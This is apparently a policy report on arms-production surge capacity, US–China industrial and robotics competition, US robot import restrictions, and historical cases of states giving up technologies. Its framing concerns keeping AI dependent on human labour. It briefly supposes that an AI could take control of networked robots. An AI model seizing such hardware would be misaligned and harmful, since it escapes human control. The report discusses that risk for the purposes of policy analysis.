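| US and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Small differences in these multipliers soon become large differences in output. A country that makes 100 fighters a year will make about 156 a year after two years if output grows 1.25-fold annually, and 784 if it grows 2.8-fold. Denain and Rivière estimate a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, excluding synthetic rubber, the highest case, and drones, the lowest.

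The multipliers measure growth once it is under way, but not the starting level or the delay before growth begins. Synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier because the American industry started from almost nothing. Even with enormous government funding, the industry took four years to build, slightly longer than the United States fought in the war. Tank and fighter production had a better start because the government could convert whole car factories to military work. This also meant fewer new cars for civilians, which the table doesn't show.

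Two of the rows need care. Denain and Rivière label the drone figures as output of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link. But they report that FPV production started with almost no factories and grew to more than 2 million drones a year, so growth of 32% a year fits world output of all drones much better. For shells, American output alone grew only about 1.3-fold a year between 2022 and March 2026, so the figure of 1.7 probably reflects faster growth in Europe, or the early months when existing plants could still add shifts.

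Wartime output also fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped. An arms maker that expects this to happen again has good reason to demand a long contract before building a plant.

### Where the chain breaks

The US Army wanted 100,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was getting 36,000, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general blamed a shortage of metal shell bodies, and in particular one highly automated factory.

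The Army spent $469 million to set up that factory in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 and was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. Two years later it had made none that met the contract's specifications. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, had adapted machines designed for an older shell, and they couldn't make the newer one accurately enough. Automation didn't help because the underlying process didn't work. General Dynamics now plans to make 20,000 a month in Mesquite, while other companies add 9,000, probably not until the end of 2028, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

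The Army was receiving 36,000 rounds a month, so another 30,000 from Mesquite would have brought the total to only 66,000. White reports that two other factories were making enough metal parts for 46,000 rounds a month, 10,000 more than the Army received. Some of that gap may be a delay between forging the shells and filling them, but Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reports that an Army spokesman also blamed supply chains and raw materials.

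Mesquite is an extreme case but not the only one. *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that the maker of a new American tank round delivered 1.5% of what it owed between 2021 and 2026. *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026) reports that the government's only plant for howitzer barrels may also fail to keep up with demand.

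A shell body is useless without explosive, and explosives have several chokepoints, materials with so few producers that they can limit everyone else's output. The United States makes RDX, a standard military explosive, at a single site in Tennessee, according to Morgan Bazilian and Matt Isler's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Governments restrict trade in one of its ingredients, acetic anhydride, because it is also used to make heroin. The country has one producer of nitrocellulose for propellants, according to Forecast International's *The Energetics Bottleneck Threatening U.S. Munitions Production* (2026), and one producer of the oxidiser in solid rocket motors, according to Contrary Research's *The American Missile Crisis*.

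New plants for these materials take years to build. The U.S. Army is paying $404 million for the first American TNT plant since the 1980s, which should be complete in February 2029, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*. Bazilian and Isler argue that a country's output in wartime depends on "the least scalable link anywhere in the chain". If they are right, a country that doubles its car factories but not its supply of RDX can't fill more shells.

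A military also needs trained people to use the weapons its factories build. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year of the war, but it was short of fuel and experienced pilots.

### How large is China's industrial lead?

China accounts for about 28% of world manufacturing and the United States for about 17%, according to World Bank figures cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). China's industry ministry puts the country's share at about 30% (China Daily, 2025). *New study finds US share of global manufacturing fall to 11 percent* (ITIF, 2025) gives a range of 26 to 30%, so the ministry's figure is plausible but at the high end.

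The World Bank figures measure value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus what they buy from other companies. A dollar of medicine counts the same as a dollar of steel, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many weapons a country could make. They also understate the American side's capacity if its allies join in. The eurozone has about 15% of world manufacturing and Japan 5%, which would bring the total with the United States to 37%. But European governments might stay out of a war over Taiwan, and their factories are far from the island.

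China's lead in shipbuilding is much larger. Its yards build more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build well under 1%. Merchant yards have docks, cranes and welders that a navy can use, and their ships can carry troops and supplies. The yards are less useful for making a submarine's reactors, sonar and weapons. The United States builds 1.2 attack submarines a year against a target of two, according to *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*, by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At this rate, the US Navy would need more than four years to replace five lost submarines.

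Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16 million drones worldwide in 2025. Chinese companies make most of the small civilian ones. Ukraine made around 4 million drones and other robotic systems that year, according to Andreas Urbanski's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. By mid-2026, the Pentagon's drone programme had ordered 22,320 drones and received fewer than 3,000.

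Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year "on command". That is about 60 times the world's current output. Denain and Rivière think a billion a year would be hard to reach by the end of 2030, even after three years of very strong demand, because companies would need far more propellers. A camera drone also needs a warhead, a fuze and a radio that resists jamming before it can serve as a weapon. China could clearly outproduce everyone else in small drones, but a billion a year is not a sensible basis for planning.

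Chinese shell and missile output can't be reliably compared with American output because there are no reliable public figures for China. Combat aircraft are easier to count because analysts can watch the factories by satellite. 19FortyFive reports estimates of 100 to 120 J-20 stealth fighters a year. FlightGlobal describes a new fighter factory in Shenyang with more than 370,000 square metres of manufacturing space. Floor area shows what China intends to build, but not how many aircraft the factory completes.

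### How long would stocks last in a war over Taiwan?

In CSIS's war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, US forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, according to Defense Daily. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. will run out of anti-ship missiles in a fight with China* reports that about 4,000 of these were JASSMs, cruise missiles that aircraft launch from a safe distance. Another 450 were LRASMs, a related missile for attacking ships, which US forces ran out of in less than a week in every game.

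The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026) puts stocks of the anti-ship missile at fewer than 250, against a requirement of more than 1,000. It adds that American warships cannot reload their missile launchers at sea, so a ship that has fired all its missiles has to return to port before additional stocks can help it.

The 2026 war with Iran made other shortages worse. The United States may have used more than half of its pre-war stock of some interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, according to CSIS. Some American officials doubt the military could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan in the near term, while others insist it has plenty of munitions.

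Factories could do little about these shortages during a short war. A Tomahawk or JASSM takes around three years to produce, and some interceptors take more than four. Missiles the Pentagon ordered years ago would keep arriving, but any it ordered after fighting began would arrive too late. Expanding a missile plant can take another 18 to 24 months.

A blockade could last longer than an invasion. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes war games that simulated up to 20 weeks of a Chinese blockade, tracking the ships that reached Taiwan and the electricity the island could generate. China needs longer than that to build an ordinary factory, though small workshops can start making cheap drones within weeks.

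These games are not forecasts, because exact missile stocks are secret and different tactics would change how quickly they ran out. The American side generally repelled the invasion despite its shortages, but its losses were so heavy that the researchers warned of a "pyrrhic victory", Task & Purpose reports. Reducing those losses would require more missiles before the war, so output in the preceding decade matters more than surge capacity.

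### Automated arms production in the United States and China

The United States has responded to these shortages partly by ordering weapons cheap enough to make in large numbers. A JASSM missile costs about $2.5 million, while the newer long-range ERAM costs about $250,000. In Iran, US forces used one-way attack drones that cost about $35,000 each. In 2026 the Army announced that it was buying 13,000 systems for shooting down drones, at roughly $15,000 each. CSIS argues that the United States and Taiwan need hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, decoys and attack craft to stop an invasion fleet.

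Weapons made in such numbers suit automated production, as phones do. But a company will buy the machinery only if it expects the orders to continue, so CSIS asks Congress to fund contracts for several years at a time. Automation is also coming to explosives production. In *America's Munitions Bottleneck Is Becoming A National Security Problem* (2026), Kevin Capozzoli, who runs an explosives company, says the industry's main weakness is its ability to keep up production during a war. His company is developing small automated plants, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument.

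China's best-known automated arms plant makes parts for the J-20 fighter. The South China Morning Post called it a dark factory and reported that it had more than doubled production efficiency and cut labour hours by over 80%. People still do the final assembly, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the report. The claims appear to come from Chinese state media, and nobody outside China has confirmed them. Satellite images support the claim that China's fighter plants have expanded, but they cannot show how many people work inside.

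Chinese state television has also shown Wing Loong military drones being built on moving assembly lines, the way cars are. Army Recognition's *China moves Wing Loong drones into mass production signaling industrialized airpower* reports that Chinese industry claims it can finish more than 100 a year at the site. The footage is good evidence that the line exists, but it doesn't confirm the annual output. State broadcaster CCTV's *China's intelligent assembly lines boost mass production of satellites* (2024) claims that a state company cut the time to make a satellite from about half a year to 20 days, with little human intervention.

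Robots entered Chinese ammunition factories earlier, partly because the work is dangerous and the factories were short of staff. IBTimes UK's *China's AI-powered ammunitions robot force to help triple production* reported a prediction that they could triple output within a decade. In South China Morning Post's *Why China’s ammunition factories are being turned over to robots*, a Chinese researcher, Xu, thought that Chinese arms plants probably used less advanced robots than American plants did, though secrecy made it hard to be sure.

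### Do robots set the limit?

A shortage of robots rarely seems to limit weapons production at present. The new American TNT plant will need only about 50 permanent workers, according to ABC News, so replacing them all with robots would hardly increase its output. The Mesquite plant had modern automation but lacked a working production process. Ukraine began making FPV drones by hand, and its greatest needs were motors, batteries, explosives and money.

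A shortage of materials can stop an automated factory as easily as a manual one. Urbanski writes that China makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints. That gives China an advantage in a long war, and more robots in American factories would increase the demand for Chinese magnets.

Robots matter more to the civilian industry that a country might convert to arms production than to existing arms factories. The electronics, car and metal companies that buy most of China's industrial robots are also well placed to make drones, vehicles and missile parts. A robot arm is easier to switch to a new product than a machine built to form one kind of shell. American arms makers also use imported robots, so a shortage would affect them.

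Robots would be more valuable in a war that lasted several years, because the army would be calling up young workers just as arms plants needed them, and robots could fill some of the gaps. This is more attractive to China and Russia because their populations are shrinking. If humanoids became good enough to build factories, run chemical plants and repair machinery, they could also shorten some of the delays that now last years. Denain and Rivière expect robots to eventually speed up the building of more robots, but only after companies have put many capable ones to work.

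### Does the larger producer win?

The historian Paul Kennedy concluded that in long wars between great powers, "victory has repeatedly gone to the side with the more flourishing productive base." CSIS applies this to a long war with China, and recent fighting gives the idea some support. In the Iran war, drones worth a few thousand dollars forced the United States to use interceptors worth millions. An attacker who can keep doing that will eventually exhaust a richer defender's stocks, even if the defender's weapons are better. 19FortyFive likewise argues that China's J-20 fighter doesn't need to match the best American aircraft if China can build enough J-20s.

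Kennedy's conclusion applies to long wars, but a war over Taiwan might be short, and quality could then count for more. In CSIS's games, American submarines did enormous damage to the invasion fleet because China is still poor at finding them, even though the United States builds so few. During the Cold War, NATO relied first on the threat of nuclear retaliation and later on stealth aircraft and precision weapons, rather than trying to match the Soviet army tank for tank. Andrew Marshall, who long led the Pentagon's office for studying military competition, thought that finding better ways to use existing technology mattered more than having the best technology.

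Geography helps both sides in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, where missiles and drones can sink its transports. But Chinese factories and bases are nearby, while American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific and use bases in Japan and Guam that Chinese missiles can reach. In a long war, China's coastal factories would also be within range of attack, so China's peacetime output is an upper limit on what it could produce during the war.

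Nuclear weapons make a repeat of the Second World War less likely. No two nuclear powers have fought each other for years with their whole economies mobilised. A government losing such a war might threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the winning side would have to take the threat seriously. That makes it riskier to rely on outproducing the enemy, although neither side can be certain a war will end quickly.

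Slowing humanoids in civilian factories would therefore have little effect on the first month of a war over Taiwan, which would depend on stockpiles, submarines and bases. It could matter in the third year, especially if the other side's robots could by then build and repair arms plants. Governments prepare for long wars as well as short ones, partly because an enemy that expects to win a long war has less reason to avoid starting one. A limit that exempted arms plants would reduce the worry about losing a long war, but it would also allow some of the most dangerous factories to run without human workers.

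## What have the United States and its allies done about Chinese robots since 2024?

The United States now treats robots as a military supply issue. Since July 2026 it has refused to approve most new models of foreign-made mobile robots for sale, and in October President Donald Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have mostly funded more robotics at home. None of these governments has tried to slow robotics so that AI stays dependent on people.

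### Proposals in Congress

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission published a brief on humanoid robots in October 2024, a year after China issued its guidelines. The commission can only advise Congress on how trade with China affects American security, so any restriction had to come from Congress or the president.

Members of Congress have since introduced several bills. The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries that Washington classes as adversaries. Another bill, which is bipartisan, would set up a National Robotics Commission. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) still listed that bill in November 2026 as introduced, the first stage in passing a law. Such commissions usually study a subject and recommend laws, so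 subsidies or limits would probably need another vote.

A third proposal would create a new military command for robot warfare under a four-star general. It is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in June in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. The House and Senate would have to agree on a final text before the bill became law.

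### The FCC's ban on new foreign-made robots

The strongest measure so far came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it cannot authorise new models of anything on the list.

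The FCC's list began in 2021 with named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made products, first drones and then routers. On 27 July 2026 a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC findings on power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and on "advanced robotic devices". The law requires the FCC to act on such findings, and it added both categories the next day.

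Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out the definition. A covered robot has to meet four conditions:

1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from a human operator, by following commands or responding to its sensors.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
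4. It has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection.

Almost any humanoid or four-legged robot would qualify. So would many robot vacuum cleaners, as Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* points out, although their inclusion may have been an accident.

The ban exempts surgical robots, artificial limbs, mobility aids, drones and certain connected vehicles. It also exempts the fixed arms that do most of the work in car and electronics plants and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, several other stationary designs. It therefore leaves out most of the machines in the international robot statistics. It covers wheeled carts that carry parts between the fixed arms, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

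The ban applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using the robots they have. Thompson Hine (2026), another law firm, describes a separate waiver that lets makers keep sending certain software updates to authorised devices until 1 January 2029. Companies can also import small batches of unapproved prototypes for testing.

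These allowances could shrink. The FCC has already proposed to stop imports of some foreign drones it had previously approved, and it could propose the same for robots.

The ban doesn't affect federal government purchases "at all", according to the FCC (2026) fact sheet. That is odd for a security measure, since government buildings are obvious targets for spying. The American Security Robotics Act would close this gap.

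### Does the ban apply to Chinese robots or to all foreign ones?

The FCC rule bars foreign-made robots from any country, as lawyers have described it. The FCC explains in its notice that the equipment is "identified by place of production, not by entity", and adds in its fact sheet that the nationality of origin makes no difference. *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, inaccurately describes the measure as a bar on new models of Chinese robots.

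A robot counts as American, rather than "foreign-produced", only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. If an American company assembles a humanoid in Texas from $20,000 worth of parts and buys $8,000 worth of them abroad, domestic parts make up 60% of the cost, so the robot is foreign-produced. If a Chinese company built robots in Ohio and met the 65% threshold, they would count as American, though other rules might still stop the company.

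Reuters describes the effect more accurately. Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoids, so a ban on foreign ones mainly affects them. Morrison Foerster also says China is widely understood to be the target.

Nationality matters again when a company asks for an exception. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) can grant a "Conditional Approval" to a robot or a class of robots. An applicant must name its directors and everyone who owns 5% or more of its shares, and disclose any foreign government influence or funding. It must list the robot's components with their countries of origin, and identify any that come from a single supplier. It must also submit a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States and report its progress every quarter.

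Allen and colleagues expect the department to weigh the applicant's nationality and ownership. Washington can therefore ban robots from every country and then readmit Japanese or German ones, without a rule that mentions China. When they wrote in August, no robot maker had been approved. By November the department had been granting approvals in batches for two months, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

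### Proclamation 11077

Trump's October decision covers far more machines but has not yet restricted any. On 28 October he signed Proclamation 11077, which the White House published as *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). It uses Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that endanger national security after the Commerce Department has investigated. The department opened this investigation in September 2025.

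The investigation covered the fixed arms that the FCC exempted, as well as computer-controlled machine tools, stamping presses, laser cutters and industrial ovens. The department concluded that these goods arrive in such quantities and circumstances that they "threaten to impair the national security" (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

The reasoning is mainly about arms production. Arms makers use robots and machine tools to build missiles, aircraft and ships, and need them to raise output in an emergency. The United States imports most types of this equipment and doesn't fully use its capacity to make its own. The department also found cybersecurity risks in equipment from "certain foreign entities", which the proclamation does not name.

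According to the proclamation, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*, American companies produced about $86 billion worth of this equipment in 2024, and the equipment supported about $7.1 trillion in shipments of manufactured goods. The second figure is roughly the value of everything American factories shipped that year. It reflects the fact that nearly every factory uses machinery, and doesn't measure how much output would be lost if imports stopped.

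Trump imposed no tariff but told the commerce secretary and the US trade representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, he can impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. Two other Section 232 cases, on aircraft and wind turbines, had also led to talks since July, so the choice of talks may have little to do with robots in particular. On 19 November, Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) still listed tariffs only as a future option.

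Business groups had argued against tariffs. The Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, told the Commerce Department that the country cannot make all the robots and machinery it needs and generally gets the rest from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Mexico. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that some machines have only one or two makers in the world, none of them American. These groups represent buyers who want cheap machinery, but the department agreed that the country depends on imports. A broad tariff would therefore fall largely on allies.

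### Money without a strategy

The United States does not appear to have a national robotics strategy or an executive order devoted to robotics. Legal 500's review of federal policy lists neither, but it does list several programmes that robot makers can use. The Department of War's Office of Strategic Capital lends money to companies expanding production of robots and industrial machinery. A joint programme with the Small Business Administration supplements private investment funds with government-guaranteed loans, and a network of manufacturing advisers helps smaller firms adopt new technology.

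Most of this support was set up for broader purposes, and robotics is one of several industries that can apply for it. China's support is aimed much more specifically at humanoids. American robot makers depend much more than Chinese ones on private investors and on customers who have to justify the price. The investment programme that Trump mentioned in October could change this, but it has no budget or rules yet.

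### What Japan, South Korea and the European Union have done

Japan named industrial robots and machine tools as critical goods under its economic security law in 2022 and set aside 41.6 billion yen to secure their supply. Its industry ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 includes 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for Japanese AI models, data infrastructure and embodied AI, only part of which will go to robots. Both measures aim to make sure that Japan, long a leading exporter of industrial robots, can still make the important parts itself, and neither keeps Chinese robots out of the country.

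South Korea's government launched the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025 with robot makers, universities and large manufacturers. It planned to invest more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) by 2030, including private money. That is less than China's State Grid reportedly planned to spend on robots in 2026. In 2025 Korea's trade commission also recommended provisional anti-dumping duties of about 21 to 44% on certain factory robots from China and Japan, after a Korean maker complained that they were unfairly cheap. Korea was protecting its own industry from Japan, a fellow US ally, as well as from China, so the duties are poor evidence that the allies are acting together against Chinese robots.

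The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 offers about 1 billion euros to spread AI through roughly ten industries, including robotics. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a change to EU cybersecurity law that would let it exclude "high-risk" foreign suppliers from critical sectors such as energy and transport. The proposal doesn't name China, and whether it would affect robots depends on how officials apply it. For now, European factories can generally buy Chinese robots.

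The EU also has a rule on the dangers of the machines themselves. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on software that keeps learning. A robot that used such software to avoid hitting people would need this assessment wherever it was made.

### What the measures are meant to achieve

The table sorts the measures by their main aim, but several have a second one. For example, the FCC's ban keeps foreign robots out, while its approvals reward companies that promise to build factories in the United States.

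| Measure | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| US: FCC listing of foreign-made mobile robots | In force since July 2026 | Keep foreign robots out |
| US: Proclamation 11077 | Talks under way, no tariff | Build more at home |
| US: American Security Robotics Act | Introduced | Keep Chinese robots out of government |
| US: National Robotics Commission | Introduced | Build more at home |
| US: robot warfare command | In a Senate committee's bill | Use more robots in war |
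| US: loans and advice for manufacturers | Operating | Build more at home |
| Japan: critical goods law and AI budget | Funded | Build more at home |
| South Korea: K-Humanoid Alliance | Operating since 2025 | Build more at home |
| South Korea: anti-dumping duties | Recommended in 2025 | Protect Korean makers |
| EU: Apply AI strategy | Adopted | Build and use more at home |
| EU: limits on high-risk suppliers | Proposed | Keep risky suppliers out |
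| EU: Machinery Regulation | Applies from 2027 | Make each machine safer |

The American ban resembles a safety measure because the agencies behind it described real dangers. They warned that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the agencies cited a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, perhaps as many as 7,000. RAND's researchers fear a similar hijacking on a larger scale.

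One way to tell the aims apart is to ask whether a rule would still apply if a factory in Ohio made an identical robot. The FCC's ban would not, provided enough of the parts were American, even though the robot could have the same software flaw and an AI that took control of it could do the same things with it. The agencies' security argument is reasonable if the danger is that Beijing might order a Chinese company to misuse its robots. But it is not a reason to want fewer robots in total, and the same agencies called advanced robotics critical to American defence and to rebuilding industry.

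Only the EU's Machinery Regulation clearly passes the test, since it applies to European robots as well. But it is a product safety rule, like the Chinese standards for humanoids, and companies can sell any number of robots that comply. None of the measures in the table limits robots because of what advanced AI could do with them. None caps the number of robots, bans human-level dexterity or requires people to remain in any part of a supply chain, and none of these governments has adopted RAND's proposed ban on AGI in robot controllers.

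The FCC's definition would also need a lot of work before a government could use it for such a limit. It covers a robot vacuum cleaner but not a fixed arm with a skilled hand, although the arm could do much more of the work that AI needs people for. Still, the FCC has shown that regulators can write a workable definition of a mobile robot and require makers to submit each new model for approval. A government could keep that system but judge robots by what they can do instead of where they come from.

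### Do import bans slow the use of robots?

A ban could slow robotics even if that isn't its purpose, by leaving buyers with fewer and more expensive machines. Drones offer the closest precedent. Tom's Hardware reports that China's exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70% from a year earlier after the FCC listed DJI, the largest Chinese maker. They fell even though the rule left existing models on sale. Tariffs may have caused part of the drop, and importers may have stocked up beforehand. The fall in imports also overstates the fall in use, because Americans kept flying the drones they already owned.

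A ban on new models may affect humanoids more than drones. Humanoid technology is changing quickly, so a robot that the FCC approved in early 2026 could be out of date by 2028. American laboratories and companies that wanted a cheap Chinese machine for research would then have to pay more or wait. The delay would affect the general-purpose robots that matter most to AI's dependence on people for physical work, but it would be small at first because few humanoids anywhere do regular work.

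The American measures have had little visible effect on ordinary factory robots. Factories in the United States installed 12% more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, while tariffs rose on many imports. Even a new tariff might not delay many purchases. Suppose a complete installation costs $150,000, including $50,000 for the robot arm, and saves the factory $75,000 a year. A 25% tariff on the arm would add $12,500 and lengthen the payback time from 24 months to 26. A tariff on all the imported equipment in the installation would lengthen it further, and some small firms would give up the project. The National Association of Manufacturers warned that tariffs raise the cost of advanced robotics and discourage investment, and estimated that up to half a trillion dollars of imports a year were at stake (NAM 2025).

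When restrictions get in the way of automation, Washington tends to relax them. In April 2026 it temporarily charged a reduced duty of 15% on fixed industrial machinery made with steel, aluminium or copper, compared with 25% on most similar goods, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. It later gave certain industrial robots further tariff relief. The FCC also granted the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing particular driverless vehicles in its American plants. Automating chip production makes AI less dependent on people, so a government that wanted to preserve that dependence would have been especially reluctant to grant this waiver.

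The ban could increase the number of robots over several years. A foreign maker that wants to sell its new humanoid in the United States now has to promise to manufacture in the country, and American start-ups have less competition from cheap Chinese machines. Many plans for American production may fail, because the parts are expensive and China controls much of the supply of magnets for robot joints. Chinese factories can sell the robots Americans don't buy to customers at home or in other countries.

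## What happened to states that gave up a technology on their own?

No government that makes or buys robots has slowed them for safety, but states have given up other technologies without waiting for their rivals to agree. Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that such restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most countries have also avoided human genetic modification without any agreement to do so, even though Grace thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

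Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces behind it are "feebler than commonly thought". Grace's list supports this, but it doesn't show what each country lost by holding back, or whether a rival took advantage. The list also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but Grace wonders whether these "just aren't useful". If they aren't, a state loses little by giving them up, so the precedents need a closer look.

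### Japan's guns and China's ocean fleets

The most famous case, Japan's abandonment of firearms, is largely a myth. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan gave up firearms for more than 200 years after 1637. By 1637, guns had long since proved more effective than swords in Japanese warfare, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's. Kirkus Reviews called the story history's one successful case of turning back the clock.

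*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. Archives show that people of every class kept guns. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, nearly one for every two households, and by 1836 they had 586. Villagers used them to hunt and to shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops.

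The authorities mainly restricted what people could do with weapons and who could carry swords. The sword rules were meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out a whole village if its people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto describes one village that took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone more reliable.

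Japan largely stopped improving its guns. It was at peace and fairly isolated, so no enemy forced it to keep up. This left it vulnerable in 1853, when American warships arrived with far better weapons, and Japan soon had to sign unequal trade treaties. But Japanese armies bought modern rifles within about fifteen years.

Perrin also thought the case proved that a country could prosper without economic growth. In *a giant step back*, the historian Richard Watt (1979) could not see how it did. Guns do little for an economy beyond protecting crops, so even if Perrin's account is right, we can learn little from it about what an economy would lose by giving up machines that make things.

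China gave up ocean expeditions, which had more economic promise. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, some with more than 27,000 men. The court then stopped sending them. They were expensive displays of imperial power that earned little, and many officials resented the eunuchs who ran them. The Mongols were the more pressing danger, and captured an emperor in 1449. China also needed its seagoing ships less after it reopened the Grand Canal, which carried grain north.

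No other state had a comparable fleet in the Indian Ocean, so none took China's place for decades. The Portuguese reached India in 1498 and in 1511 seized Malacca, a port whose rulers had paid tribute to the Ming. Chinese ships still beat Portuguese squadrons off China's coast in 1521 and 1522, so China lost influence abroad long before its security at home suffered. But by the 1520s it no longer had the shipyards or experienced crews for another expedition on Zheng He's scale, and replacing them would have taken years.

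Private Chinese merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally, and Europe's industrial lead came more than three centuries later, so blaming China's later decline on this decision goes too far. But the case shows that restraint can harm a state long after the officials who chose it have died.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 US President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he renounced toxins too. The American programme had just become fully effective after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The government destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defences.

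Nixon's administration said the effects of biological weapons were hard to predict. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little by destroying its stockpile. It stood to gain if other countries followed, because biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, and a superpower would have been worse off in a world where many small states had them.

Many states did follow, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. After the Cold War, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had never stopped, as New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons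 Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts.

American restraint probably didn't cause the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme began before Nixon's decision, and new methods of genetic engineering gave its scientists reasons to expand it. But American restraint didn't reassure them. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. They had no way to check, since a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

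This did the United States little harm, because the Soviet Union never attacked it with germs and nuclear deterrence remained. The world was still in more danger than people would have assumed from the treaty. If the aim of slowing robots is to keep AI dependent on people, a rival that cheats in this way defeats that aim even if it never attacks anyone.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa dismantled the bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed their existence in 1993, and international inspectors then examined the programme's records and sites.

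South Africa's nuclear bombs had lost most of their purpose by 1989. The country had built them partly out of fear of Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa, but Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Cold War was ending. None of South Africa's neighbours had nuclear weapons or was trying to get them. The government also wanted to end its international isolation, and some of its members may not have wanted to leave the bombs to a future black-majority government.

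South Africa gained trade and diplomatic standing after it gave up its nuclear weapons, and no neighbour exploited the decision. It also kept its highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of a uranium bomb to make, which made the decision easier to reverse, though the uranium was under inspection.

Ukraine fared much worse. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, and it gave them up as part of a deal rather than on its own. Still, the contrast suggests that South Africa's location was the main reason it lost little by disarming.

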